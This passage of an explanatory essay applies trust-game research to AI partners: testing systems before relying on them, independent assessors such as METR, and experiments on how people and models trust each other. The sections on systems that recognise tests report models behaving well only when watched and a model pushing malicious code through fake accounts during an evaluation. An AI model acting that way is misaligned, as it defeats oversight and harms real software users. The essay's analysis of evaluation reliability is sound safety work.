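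The government's plans aim at both problems. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a proposed regulator that could penalise AI companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents rapidly. The review also suggested a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The offence could cover a model that pursued an unwanted aim, because a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company wanted the harm. In July, after a separate incident involving OpenAI's models, an expert quoted by the science news service Scimex (2026) worried that institutions would use "The AI went rogue" to avoid responsibility, and the offence would address that too. A court would still have to decide which steps were reasonable, which depends partly on what the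 company could have learned about the agent before giving it access to live websites.

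## Testing an automated partner before relying on it

Ann can't test a copy of Ben to find out whether he will keep her $100. But someone with access to a program can sometimes run a copy of it on a made-up task and see what it does. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analyzed how the option of paying for such a test changes a trust game.

### A trust game with a $7,000 test

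In one example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company offers to manage the money with its AI system. If the company acts honestly, the money earns $50,000, which the two split equally. But the company may have instructed the system to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. If Alice rejects the offer, neither side gains anything.

Alice could gain $25,000 or lose $100,000, so by Coleman's rule her break-even probability is 100/125, or 80%. The company's temptation is $125,000. If it cares only about money, it will cheat, so Alice leaves her savings in the bank.

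Now suppose the company shares part of the system's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the system in isolation. Kovařík and colleagues assume that this test always reveals whether the system will cheat. Alice invests if it passes and walks away if it fails, and she pays the $7,000 either way. If q is the chance of good faith, her average gain in thousands of dollars is

```
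walk away        0
test first       25q - 7
trust blindly    25q - 100(1 - q)
```

Testing first is better than walking away if q is above 28%, and better than trusting blindly if q is below 93%. The test therefore lets Alice consider companies with q far below the 80% she would need without it.

### Why some cheating survives

These thresholds treat q as fixed, but the company chooses whether to cheat and knows that Alice may test. If it never cheated, she would have no reason to spend $7,000 on a test, and once she stopped testing, it could take her money. If she tested every time, the company would earn nothing by cheating, so it would stop, and her tests would be a waste of money.

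Kovařík and colleagues therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. In the cooperative equilibrium of this game, the company sometimes cheats and Alice sometimes skips the test.

The company's cheating rate, d, has to make testing and blind trust equally good for Alice. Otherwise she would always do one or the other. A test costs her $7,000 and saves her $100,000 if the company is cheating:

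```
cost of a test  =  average loss it prevents
     $7k        =  d x $100k
      d         =  7%
```

Alice's rate of blind trust, b, has to make keeping faith and cheating equally good for the company. Keeping faith earns it $25,000 whether or not she tests. Cheating earns it $150,000, but only when she doesn't test:

```
keep faith  =  cheat
   $25k     =  b x $150k
    b       =  1/6
```

So Alice trusts blindly with probability 1/6 and tests with probability 5/6. The company gains $25,000 on average, and Alice gains $16,250 (93% of $25,000, minus $7,000). Without the test, both would gain nothing.

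Alice still gets $8,750 less than she would from a company she could safely trust without testing. On average, she spends $5,833 on tests, misses $1,750 in profit because some systems would have cheated, and loses $1,167 to theft. She loses her entire savings in about 12 deals out of 1,000. The 7% could be the chance that a company randomly chooses to cheat, or the share of dishonest companies in a market where Alice can't tell them apart.

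Alice could do better if she could commit to a testing rule. The company would never cheat if it knew that she would test slightly more than five times in six, whatever she thought of it. She would then gain about $19,200 on average. The rule would be hard to keep, because every test would come back clean and anyone looking for savings would soon propose dropping the tests.

### Cheaper tests and the deal that never happens

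One might expect Alice to test more often when tests are cheaper. In the cooperative equilibrium she doesn't:

| Cost of a test | How often the company cheats | How often Alice tests | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 |
| $20,000 | 20% | 5/6 | $0 |

Her testing rate depends on what the company could gain by cheating, which the price of a test doesn't affect. When tests become cheaper, the company cheats less, because a cheap test is worth buying even against a small risk. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that a change in the cost of testing alters only the tested player's behaviour, except at a limited number of prices where the equilibrium changes abruptly. By contrast, when Ann could check repeatedly and the share of exploiters was fixed, she had good reason to check more as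 checks became cheaper.

Alice can test less often only if someone reduces the company's gain from cheating. If the company could keep only $50,000 of what it stole, she would need to test only half the time. If a test costs more than $20,000, it is never worth buying, and the game is the same as it was without tests.

Even with the $7,000 test available, there is also an equilibrium with no deal. If Alice thinks the chance of good faith is below 28%, she declines the deal without testing. The company then earns nothing whether or not its system is honest, so it has no reason to make the system honest, and her pessimism may be correct.

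The company could break the deadlock by paying Alice slightly more than the test costs. She would then always test, so the company would do best by not cheating her. But Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, point out that someone paid to test is tempted to do a cursory job and keep the difference. It would be safer for the company to make its system easier to examine.

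### When testing helps, and when it does harm

Alice's example illustrates a general result. Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the partner could visibly commit to a move in advance, so the only obstacle is that the truster can't be sure what the partner will do. They prove that if testing takes few enough resources, such a game has an equilibrium with some testing that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it. The proof's one technical condition is that whenever two replies are equally good for the truster, the partner doesn't care which she picks.

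Outside this class, testing may help only one player. In a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, it can help only the tester. In other games, testing can hurt the tester, even when it is free and optional. In one example, the tester gets 2 and the other player gets 1 when testing is impossible. Free testing adds an equilibrium in which the other player commits to a tougher move, knowing the tester will see it and adapt, so the tester gets 1 and the other player gets 2.

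Testing harms both players when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose one player invites another to start a business that will earn each of them 100. The second player would keep her profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first could try to guess it, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means prison, so he wouldn't. If he could easily run a copy of her, however, he would learn the password and steal the money. She foresees this and turns down the business, so neither earns the 100. Unlike Alice, the tester here is the potential thief rather than the potential victim.

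Similarly, a supplier that could run a company's AI negotiating agent in advance might find out the highest price the agent would accept. Before sharing a system for testing, its owner should ask what else a tester could learn from it.

### Partners that randomise

A test like Alice's reveals exactly what the system will do, unless the system makes some choices at random. In that case, the tester can learn only the odds of those choices. Kovařík and colleagues show in the 2024 paper that this can remove the benefit of testing entirely.

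In one example, Alice is deciding whether to lend $100,000 to Bob, who sends a robot to act for him. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob gain $20,000 each. If it cheats, Bob gains the $100,000 that Alice loses. Lending therefore breaks even for Alice, on average, when the probability that the robot will cooperate is 100/120, or about 83%. Testing the robot costs $2,000.

Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always keeps faith. He could send one that does so 99% of the time, and Alice would still lend after testing it. He can go down to 85%, where her average gain from lending just covers the cost of the test. He can even go down to 83%, because Alice will already have paid for the test when she decides whether to lend, and lending is still no worse than walking away. But her average gain from lending is then zero, so she has no reason to pay for a test. If she doesn't test, Bob does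 best by sending a robot that always cheats, so she doesn't lend.

Testing works again if Alice can secretly limit how much she risks. Suppose she can choose a safer arrangement in which good faith earns each of them $10,000 and cheating moves only $25,000 from her to Bob. The robot can't tell which arrangement she has chosen. Bob earns more if she chooses the full loan, so his robot has to act in good faith often enough for her to prefer it, about 88% of the time. At that rate she gains almost $6,000 on average from the full loan, enough to make a $2,000 test worthwhile.

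Some cheating remains here too. At these prices, Bob picks a robot that always cheats in 8% of cases. Alice tests about 31% of the time and otherwise uses the safer arrangement without testing. She gains about $3,400 on average and he gains about $17,200. The secrecy is essential. Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the odds can't improve the outcome for both sides if the partner sees the truster's move before acting. The partner can then be just reliable enough at each level of trust that the truster gains nothing extra.

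A program can also solve the password problem by picking its password at random. A tester then learns only that the choice is random, so the money stays safe.

One clean run proves little about a system that behaves randomly. A system that cheats 20% of the time has an 80% chance of passing a single test, and it takes 14 tests to bring its chance of passing them all below 5%. For a system that cheats 1% of the time, it takes 299. Software can be tested that many times, but the trials have to be independent and resemble the real task.

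### Systems that recognise a test

Kovařík and colleagues assume that the system either doesn't know it is in a test or can't act on that knowledge. They warn that this may become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable. They also assume that Alice deals with the same system she tested, although a dishonest company could give her fake code or change the system afterwards.

Suppose a system meant to cheat behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and Alice initially thinks it equally likely to be honest or a cheat. The more tests a cheating system recognises, the less a pass is worth:

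| Share of tests a cheating system recognises | Chance that a system that passes is honest |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |

Deterrence fails even sooner. If Alice tests every time and a cheating system recognises a share r of the tests, the company earns r × $150,000 on average by cheating, compared with $25,000 by not cheating. Cheating pays better once r is above one in six, and more tests of the same kind won't change that.

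In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the model Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A model that suspects a test everywhere, including in real use, can't use its suspicion to tell when cheating is safe, so this finding doesn't make r 96%. But it does mean that Alice can't assume the model is unaware that it's being tested. Before she gives much weight to a pass, she needs evidence that the system behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

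The evidence is mixed on whether tests show how a system will behave in real work. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study from OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate a lot, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. A model may therefore fail because it has misunderstood what the testers want, and a test can make a system look worse than it is.

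*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This may fit Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the line reveals the test's purpose as well as its existence. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one task.

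Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs of the same thing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an automated judge found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic reported little about how far the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Alice would need to know both. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore lab Neo Research found several Chinese models that also recognised safety tests and changed their answers.

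### Bad behaviour in a test still counts

A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software that real people maintained. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a developer to approve it.

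Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

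They therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right, because a system that cheats only when it believes nothing is real can still do great damage if it mistakes a real situation for a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the system has recognised the test, much as Ann learns little from inspecting Ben's work in a month when he expects her. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models did better in such tests because of better training or because they recognised the tests.

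Alice can measure how much a system's behaviour depends on being told it is being tested by running the same task with and without a notice that it is a test, and then with different stated purposes. If the results hardly change, a pass is stronger evidence, although the system might recognise the test without any notice. She can also build tests from real past jobs, which give fewer clues than invented ones, and keep monitoring the system after she starts relying on it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

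### Outside assessors

Few customers have $7,000 to spend on a test, or the access to run one. If 1,000 people in Alice's position each tested five times in six, they would spend about $5.8 million. A single assessor could run one test and publish the result for $7 per customer, or run a test a hundred times more thorough for $700 per customer. This works better for software than for repairmen, because every customer can get an identical copy of the system the assessor tested. An assessor who routinely tests every system also solves Alice's problem of keeping to a rule.

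But customers now have to trust the assessor. If a cheating system would get past the assessor more than one time in six, the company in Alice's game would still do better by cheating. It makes no difference to Alice whether the system recognised the test, the assessor was careless or the company suppressed the result. So the terms on which assessors work matter as much as their skill.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator, was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does. It also says they need expertise and shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company provides equipment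 and workspace and can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions.

Even a company that couldn't veto a report might leave customers exposed by delaying it, because the warning could reach them after they had handed over their savings.

The power to remove evidence can weaken a report considerably. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and to say whether its findings depended on them. Readers can therefore see how much they have to take on METR's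 word, though they can't check the missing evidence themselves.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to add this.

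Four days later, METR (2026) published, under different terms, a summary of its tests of Mythos 5.2. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. A customer who sees METR's name on a report should therefore find out which terms applied.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before the October announcement that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The October terms partly address these objections by letting METR publish without permission. But METR still needs Anthropic's cooperation to see anything, and it can't stop the company from releasing a model.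 If a company ends an assessor's access soon after a critical report, customers should treat that as a bad sign about the company.

An assessment also covers only the question the assessor asked. METR's reports on Anthropic concern how fast AI is speeding up AI research and whether that could lead to catastrophe. Ann can't learn from them whether a shop has set up its assistant to recommend the $90 valve, even if the assistant runs on a model that METR examined. To find out, someone has to test the shop's version with the shop's instructions in place.

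## How people treat machine partners in experiments

If Ann would feel betrayed by Ben but would see a software fault as bad luck, she needs better odds to trust Ben than to trust the software. *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025) tested whether people make this distinction. Participants played a trust game with either a human or a machine that reproduced human choices at the same rates, so both were equally likely to cheat.

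Whether the partner was a human or a machine didn't change what people expected their partner to do or how they felt about unknown odds. Both factors influenced trust, but people still trusted the human less after the researchers controlled for them. While people were deciding whether to trust their partner, facial-expression software also detected more anger in those who faced a human.

This partly answers Li, Turmunkh and Wakker, who argued that attitudes to unknown odds could produce what looks like betrayal aversion. The anger is consistent with a fear of betrayal, though people may also resent the idea of someone else pocketing their money. Houser, Schunk and Winter, however, found no such aversion when they compared human partners with computers.

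Suppose Ann is spending her own money. If Ben betrayed her, it would hurt her as much as losing another $80, while if a machine failed, she would lose only the money. If each is 70% likely to cooperate, she should turn Ben down and accept the machine.

### Cheating a machine

People also behave differently when the machine is the one at risk. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which nearly 2,000 people each played one game with an anonymous human or an AI. In the trust game, both players got 30 points if the first player declined to trust the second. If the first player trusted, the second could keep faith, which gave each of them 70 points, or cheat, which gave the second player 100 and the first nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so cheating earned the second player 60 cents more than keeping faith.

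The researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason much as people do, and they set it to cooperate as often as people had in the same role. The table gives the share of people who cooperated in each game. Chicken is another name for the snowdrift game.

| Game | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, going first | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, keeping faith | 75% | 34% |
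| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

People expected the AI to behave no worse than a human. Among those in the partner's role, 79% predicted that a human would trust them and 83% that the AI would. But once the AI had trusted them, about two in three cheated it. Trusting a partner in this game raises the average score only if the partner cooperates more than 43% of the time. People cooperated that often with humans but not with the AI, which would average about 24 points by trusting them and 30 by declining.

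The stag hunt helps explain why. By letting down a cooperative partner in that game, participants would have given up half of their own 100 points, although they would have finished ahead of the machine. Few let their partner down, and the small difference between human and AI partners could be due to chance. People apparently wanted the extra money more than they wanted to beat a machine.

Isoni and Sugden argued that people who trust a partner are not thereby showing kindness, because they stand to gain if the partner keeps faith. The same objection could also apply to the AI. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a "reciprocity game" in which the second player could take a risk for the first player's benefit with nothing extra to gain. The first player then chose between $1 each and $2 for himself alone. When the second player was a human, 43% of first players shared the money, compared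 with only 22% when it was an AI. Those who cheated the AI also felt much less guilty than those who cheated a human.

A more serious objection is that cheating a program may harm nobody. In four of the experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the trust game. But a participant might reasonably prefer 60 cents for himself to 60 cents for an unnamed organisation.

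The habit also varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans from the earlier study. In Japan, 56% of partners cooperated with the AI and 66% with a human. Japanese participants who cheated an AI rated their guilt 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans rated theirs 0.7 after cheating an AI and 1.5 after cheating a human.

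The ten-point gap in Japan was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculate that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. Japanese people may therefore exploit machines a little. The evidence that they do so less than Americans is stronger, at least in the trust game. The guilt scores may explain this difference, but people who have decided to cheat may also talk themselves out of feeling guilty.

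People who send a program to deal on their behalf can't assume that others will be as honest with it as they would be with a person. Ann takes this risk if her automated buyer pays strangers in advance. Karpus and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. If other drivers know that a car will always give way, they have good reason to push in front of it.

### When a person stands behind the program

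Ann's automated buyer would spend her money, so cheating it would hurt her. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied this situation with 2,905 people in the main experiment. Each game had two human players, but ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of them, who still received the money.

In one trust game, the truster could send 2 units, which the experimenters tripled, and the partner could return any part of the 6. People trusted a human 74% of the time and ChatGPT 62% of the time. When people played the partner, they returned an average of 2.55 units if a human had decided to trust them and 2.35 if ChatGPT had.

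This second difference is far smaller than the one Karpus and colleagues found among Americans. The presence of a human victim may explain why, although the games differed in other ways. A partner here could return a little less and did not have to choose between fairness and taking everything. Dvorak and colleagues also asked the same people how they would treat a human and ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to give different answers.

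The lower trust in ChatGPT was partly justified, because it returned little of the money people sent it. In the stag hunt, however, ChatGPT always cooperated, so a player who also cooperated earned 8 units, while one who played safe earned 5. Yet 30% of people played safe with ChatGPT, compared with 24% with a human. General suspicion of machines therefore lost people money in the stag hunt, though it had protected them in the other game. The researchers used a version of ChatGPT from early 2023, so its choices are a poor guide to what current models would do.

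When people didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they acted as if they faced a person. The players who could delegate to ChatGPT seem to have anticipated this, handing over 38% of their decisions when the other player would know and 41% when it was secret. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that people and organisations lose trust by disclosing that they use AI. Ann should be careful not to distrust a repairman just because he tells her that a program wrote his estimate, since a cheat would probably hide that.

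People may also object to the delegation itself. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate ways of dividing £10 between two people, chosen either by one of them or by a language model acting for that person, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so their ratings reflect what they thought others would approve of.

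An equal split scored highest in both cases, but its score was about 0.2 lower when the model made it. The recipient gets £5 either way, so the money can't explain the difference. Eight of the eleven possible splits scored significantly lower when the model made them.

In a second experiment with 1,505 Americans, the recipient could reject the offer, leaving both sides with nothing. People found it more acceptable to reject a model's offer than a person's, but the difference was clear only for generous offers of 6 to 10 units out of 10. They did not mind a model rejecting a human's offer. People may therefore reject a good offer because a program made it on someone's behalf, though Niszczota and Antoniou measured opinions about rejecting offers, not how often people reject them.

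### Learning which partner is better

Many programs now return more than people do, so people who avoid them can earn less. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, had 675 people play repeated rounds of an investment game with a choice of partner. A truster with 10 points could ask two candidates a question, read their replies, and then invest in one of them or keep the points. The experimenters tripled the investment to 30. In some groups, a third of the players were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the experimenters did not tell participants in the first study.

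The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the people in the same groups returned 11.4, so a truster gained 9.1 points by choosing a bot and 1.4 by choosing a person. The bots were easy to tell apart in principle, since their messages were about two and a half times as long as people's. But trusters who invested chose people 53% of the time, hardly different from chance. They expected the bots to return only 13.7 points, and by the last round they expected as much from people, who were then returning 9.7. Trusters had noticed that some candidates were generous, but they attributed the bots' behaviour to humans.

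In a second study, Jiang and colleagues labelled the bots in half of the groups. Trusters avoided the labelled bots at first, but came to prefer them after learning how much bots and humans each returned. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a larger set of three experiments with 975 people.

An earlier study, described in Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*, had found that disclosure simply reduced cooperation. The results may differ partly because Jiang and colleagues showed trusters what both candidates would have returned, including the one they had rejected. Ann rarely has this information. If she avoids automated services from the start, she will never find out what they would have done for her, as with the repairmen she turns down.

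What people are told about a partner can change how they behave, even when it is false. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against the same language model, introduced to them as a human, a rule-based program or a language model. The label significantly affected how much people cooperated, although the sample is small. Ann can guard against this by recording her results with people and programs separately and comparing them, instead of relying on her impressions.

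### Following a faulty machine

Some people rely on a machine after it has given them good reason not to. Paul Robinette and colleagues, in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), had a robot lead 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving through the door they had come in by, although half of them had just seen it lose its way. An emergency leaves little time to think, and people may assume that an emergency robot is designed to find the way out.

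People can also trust a machine too much because they enjoy its company. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people chatted for seven days with two partners, without knowing that one was a language model. Both partners followed the same instructions, modelled on romance scams. Participants trusted the model more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and 46% agreed when it asked them to try an app. After the researchers revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 correctly picked it out, so they had seen enough to recognise it but had not asked themselves whether either partner was a machine.

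PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes research in which just giving an AI financial adviser a name made people more willing to accept its advice. Their feeling that the adviser cared about them mattered more than their confidence in its analysis. A dishonest company can easily give its adviser a name, so Ann should give the name no weight.

People can also overrate a machine's reasoning. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played three-player games in which each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average won. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so, everyone chooses 0. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and those who chose 0 often cited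 the models' reasoning ability. Both models, which are now old, chose 50. Any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50, so overrating the models didn't reduce the students' winnings, and nobody could have detected the mistake from the winnings alone.

### Abandoning a machine after one error

People can also trust a machine too little, giving up on a good system because it has failed once. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore make errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. People who have not watched an algorithm fail often favor its advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people followed the same advice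 more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

But people sometimes keep relying on a machine after seeing it make errors. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had 148 people play 20 rounds with each of six partners, some labelled human and some AI. A program decided whether each partner returned money, using a fixed chance of 25%, 50% or 75%. People invested equally in both types at first, but over time they invested more in the AI partners and were less likely to stop investing in them after a loss. Investment in human partners fell faster when they rarely paid back, but how often AI partners paid back made no significant difference to how investment in them changed over time.

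The two results may differ because the participants faced different choices. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could turn to a human forecast instead, and many people expect a calculation to be right every time. Tan and colleagues' participants could only invest or keep their money, and a machine's failure to pay may have felt more like bad luck than an insult. If so, people may be slower to leave a machine that cheats them, because anger helps drive people away from a cheat.

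Suppose Ann picks the wrong part 15% of the time and a shopping assistant does so 5% of the time. The assistant has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 20 recommendations. If she drops it over one mistake and goes back to choosing for herself, she will make three times as many mistakes, so she should compare its error rate with her own rather than expect it to make none.

But one error can reveal more about a program than about a person. If Ben misreads a boiler's model number, he will probably read the next one correctly, while a program may misread the same number every time. Ann can ask the assistant about that boiler again, and about a few similar ones. If it keeps failing on one make, she can choose those parts herself and use the assistant for the rest. In a later study, Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm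 if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Being able to correct a good assistant may keep Ann from abandoning it, but she should check whether her corrections improve its choices.

A player can avoid staying with a bad partner by setting a limit before she starts, such as leaving after three failures in the first five rounds. With this rule, she would leave 90% of partners who keep faith 25% of the time, but only 10% of those who keep faith 75% of the time. The rule works equally well for people and programs, provided she applies it to both.

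Which mistake Ann is likely to make depends on her situation:

| Situation | Likely mistake | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the partner is a program and hasn't tried it | Turning down a good partner | A few low-stakes trials, or results from other customers |
| A friendly stranger online asks for a favour | Trusting a program, or whoever runs it, because it is pleasant | Asking whether it could be a program, and checking the request outside the chat |
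| She has to act quickly on a machine's directions | Following it despite an obvious fault | A fact she can see for herself, such as the door she came in by |
| A program that usually does well makes a visible error | Abandoning it for something worse | The error rate of whatever she would use instead |
| A program lets her down again and again | Putting it down to bad luck | A limit she set beforehand, the same as for a person |

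## Letting an AI agent decide whom to trust

Suppose Ann leaves the repair to an AI agent, which finds Ben, agrees on a price and pays him $100 from her account. The agent decides whether to trust Ben, but if he disappears, Ann loses the money. She now has to consider how well the agent judges other people and agents, as well as whether it will do what she wants.

The agent can also increase Ann's exposure by what it tells Ben. The repair is worth $160 to her, so she gains $60 at his price of $100. If the agent mentions the $160 while negotiating, Ben might hold out for $155. Her gain from an honest repair would then fall to $5, her exposure would rise to $155, and her break-even probability would go from 62.5% to 97%.

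### What models expect from a partner

In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) measured how trustworthy 20 language models expect people to be in the investment game. They showed each model five past exchanges and asked what share of the tripled money the next partner would return. They then generated five new exchanges from its answer, asked again, and repeated this 30 times. Because the model saw only the latest five exchanges, the influence of the starting figures faded and its answers settled on what it expected by default.

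Human partners in Johnson and Mislin's pooled experiments returned 37% on average. GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the human data, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected lower returns. Small differences matter because a truster breaks even at a return of one third. A 37% return would give an agent $1.11 back for each dollar it sends, while a 32% return would give it 96 cents, so an agent that expects 32% should keep the money.

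GPT-4.1's forecast also depended on who was sending the money. It ranged from 30% to 45% across descriptions of the sender, which included occupations and public figures, so some senders were forecast to profit and others to lose.

In all these tests the models made forecasts in the role of a researcher and risked no money. The forecasts are only modest evidence of how a model would act. They helped Yan and colleagues predict how much GPT-4.1 returned when it played the partner (a correlation of 0.82), but a calculation that started without a forecast of returns did almost as well (0.79).

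### How training changes whom a model trusts

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained models on different descriptions of people, then had them choose how much to send. The models were copies of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, trained on four sets of about 12,000 invented documents. The sets covered the same tasks, but each described AI users differently, as mostly helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own, or just getting the task done. Kumar and colleagues call the copies trained on helpful users prosocial and those trained on exploitative users antisocial.

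Each model had $10 and could see how its partner had treated ten earlier trusters. In some games, a random device with the same record decided how much to return, and the other player kept the rest. The models sent these average amounts:

| Who decides the return | Past returns | Prosocial model | Antisocial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| A user of AI assistants | Generous | $8.60 | $3.70 |
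| A random device | Generous | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.40 | $7.20 |

The antisocial model's choices look like an extreme form of betrayal aversion, since it sent almost nothing to an exploitative person but most of its money to an equally bad device. Ann would want neither model to spend her money, because the antisocial one wasted money on the device and the prosocial one sent $4.30 to someone who had exploited ten people in a row. Strangely, both had sent nothing when they saw only three bad exchanges.

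Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B. Its antisocial version also sent more to an exploitative device than to an exploitative person ($3.50 versus $1.50), but its prosocial version sent the device even more ($6.50). The detailed pattern therefore depends on the model, though what both models had read affected how much they sent.

When documents about exploitative users made up just 1% of the training text, Qwen endorsed their account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% without them. Ann can't know what text her agent's model was trained on, but she can show the agent the same invented record several times, changing only whether the seller is described as a person, a company or another AI agent, and see whether it offers different terms. She should look for too much suspicion as well as too little. The antisocial model attributed bad intentions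 to 78% of harmless requests, and an agent like that would turn away honest repairmen without Ann knowing.

### Stated trust and actual trust

Asking an agent how much it trusts someone is a poor way to predict what it will do. The antisocial Qwen model scored low on a questionnaire about trusting people, yet it sent more money to strangers than the original model did. When the partner was an AI user with a generous record, the prosocial and antisocial models both predicted they would get about $15 back if they sent $10, but the antisocial model sent less than half as much as the prosocial one.

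In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) compared stated and actual trust in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. They tried to build trust between two copies of a model through friendly conversation, a prewritten dialogue, or an instruction describing a close relationship. They then gave one copy a trust questionnaire, offered it investments with budgets of up to $100,000, and tested whether the other copy could talk it out of an opinion.

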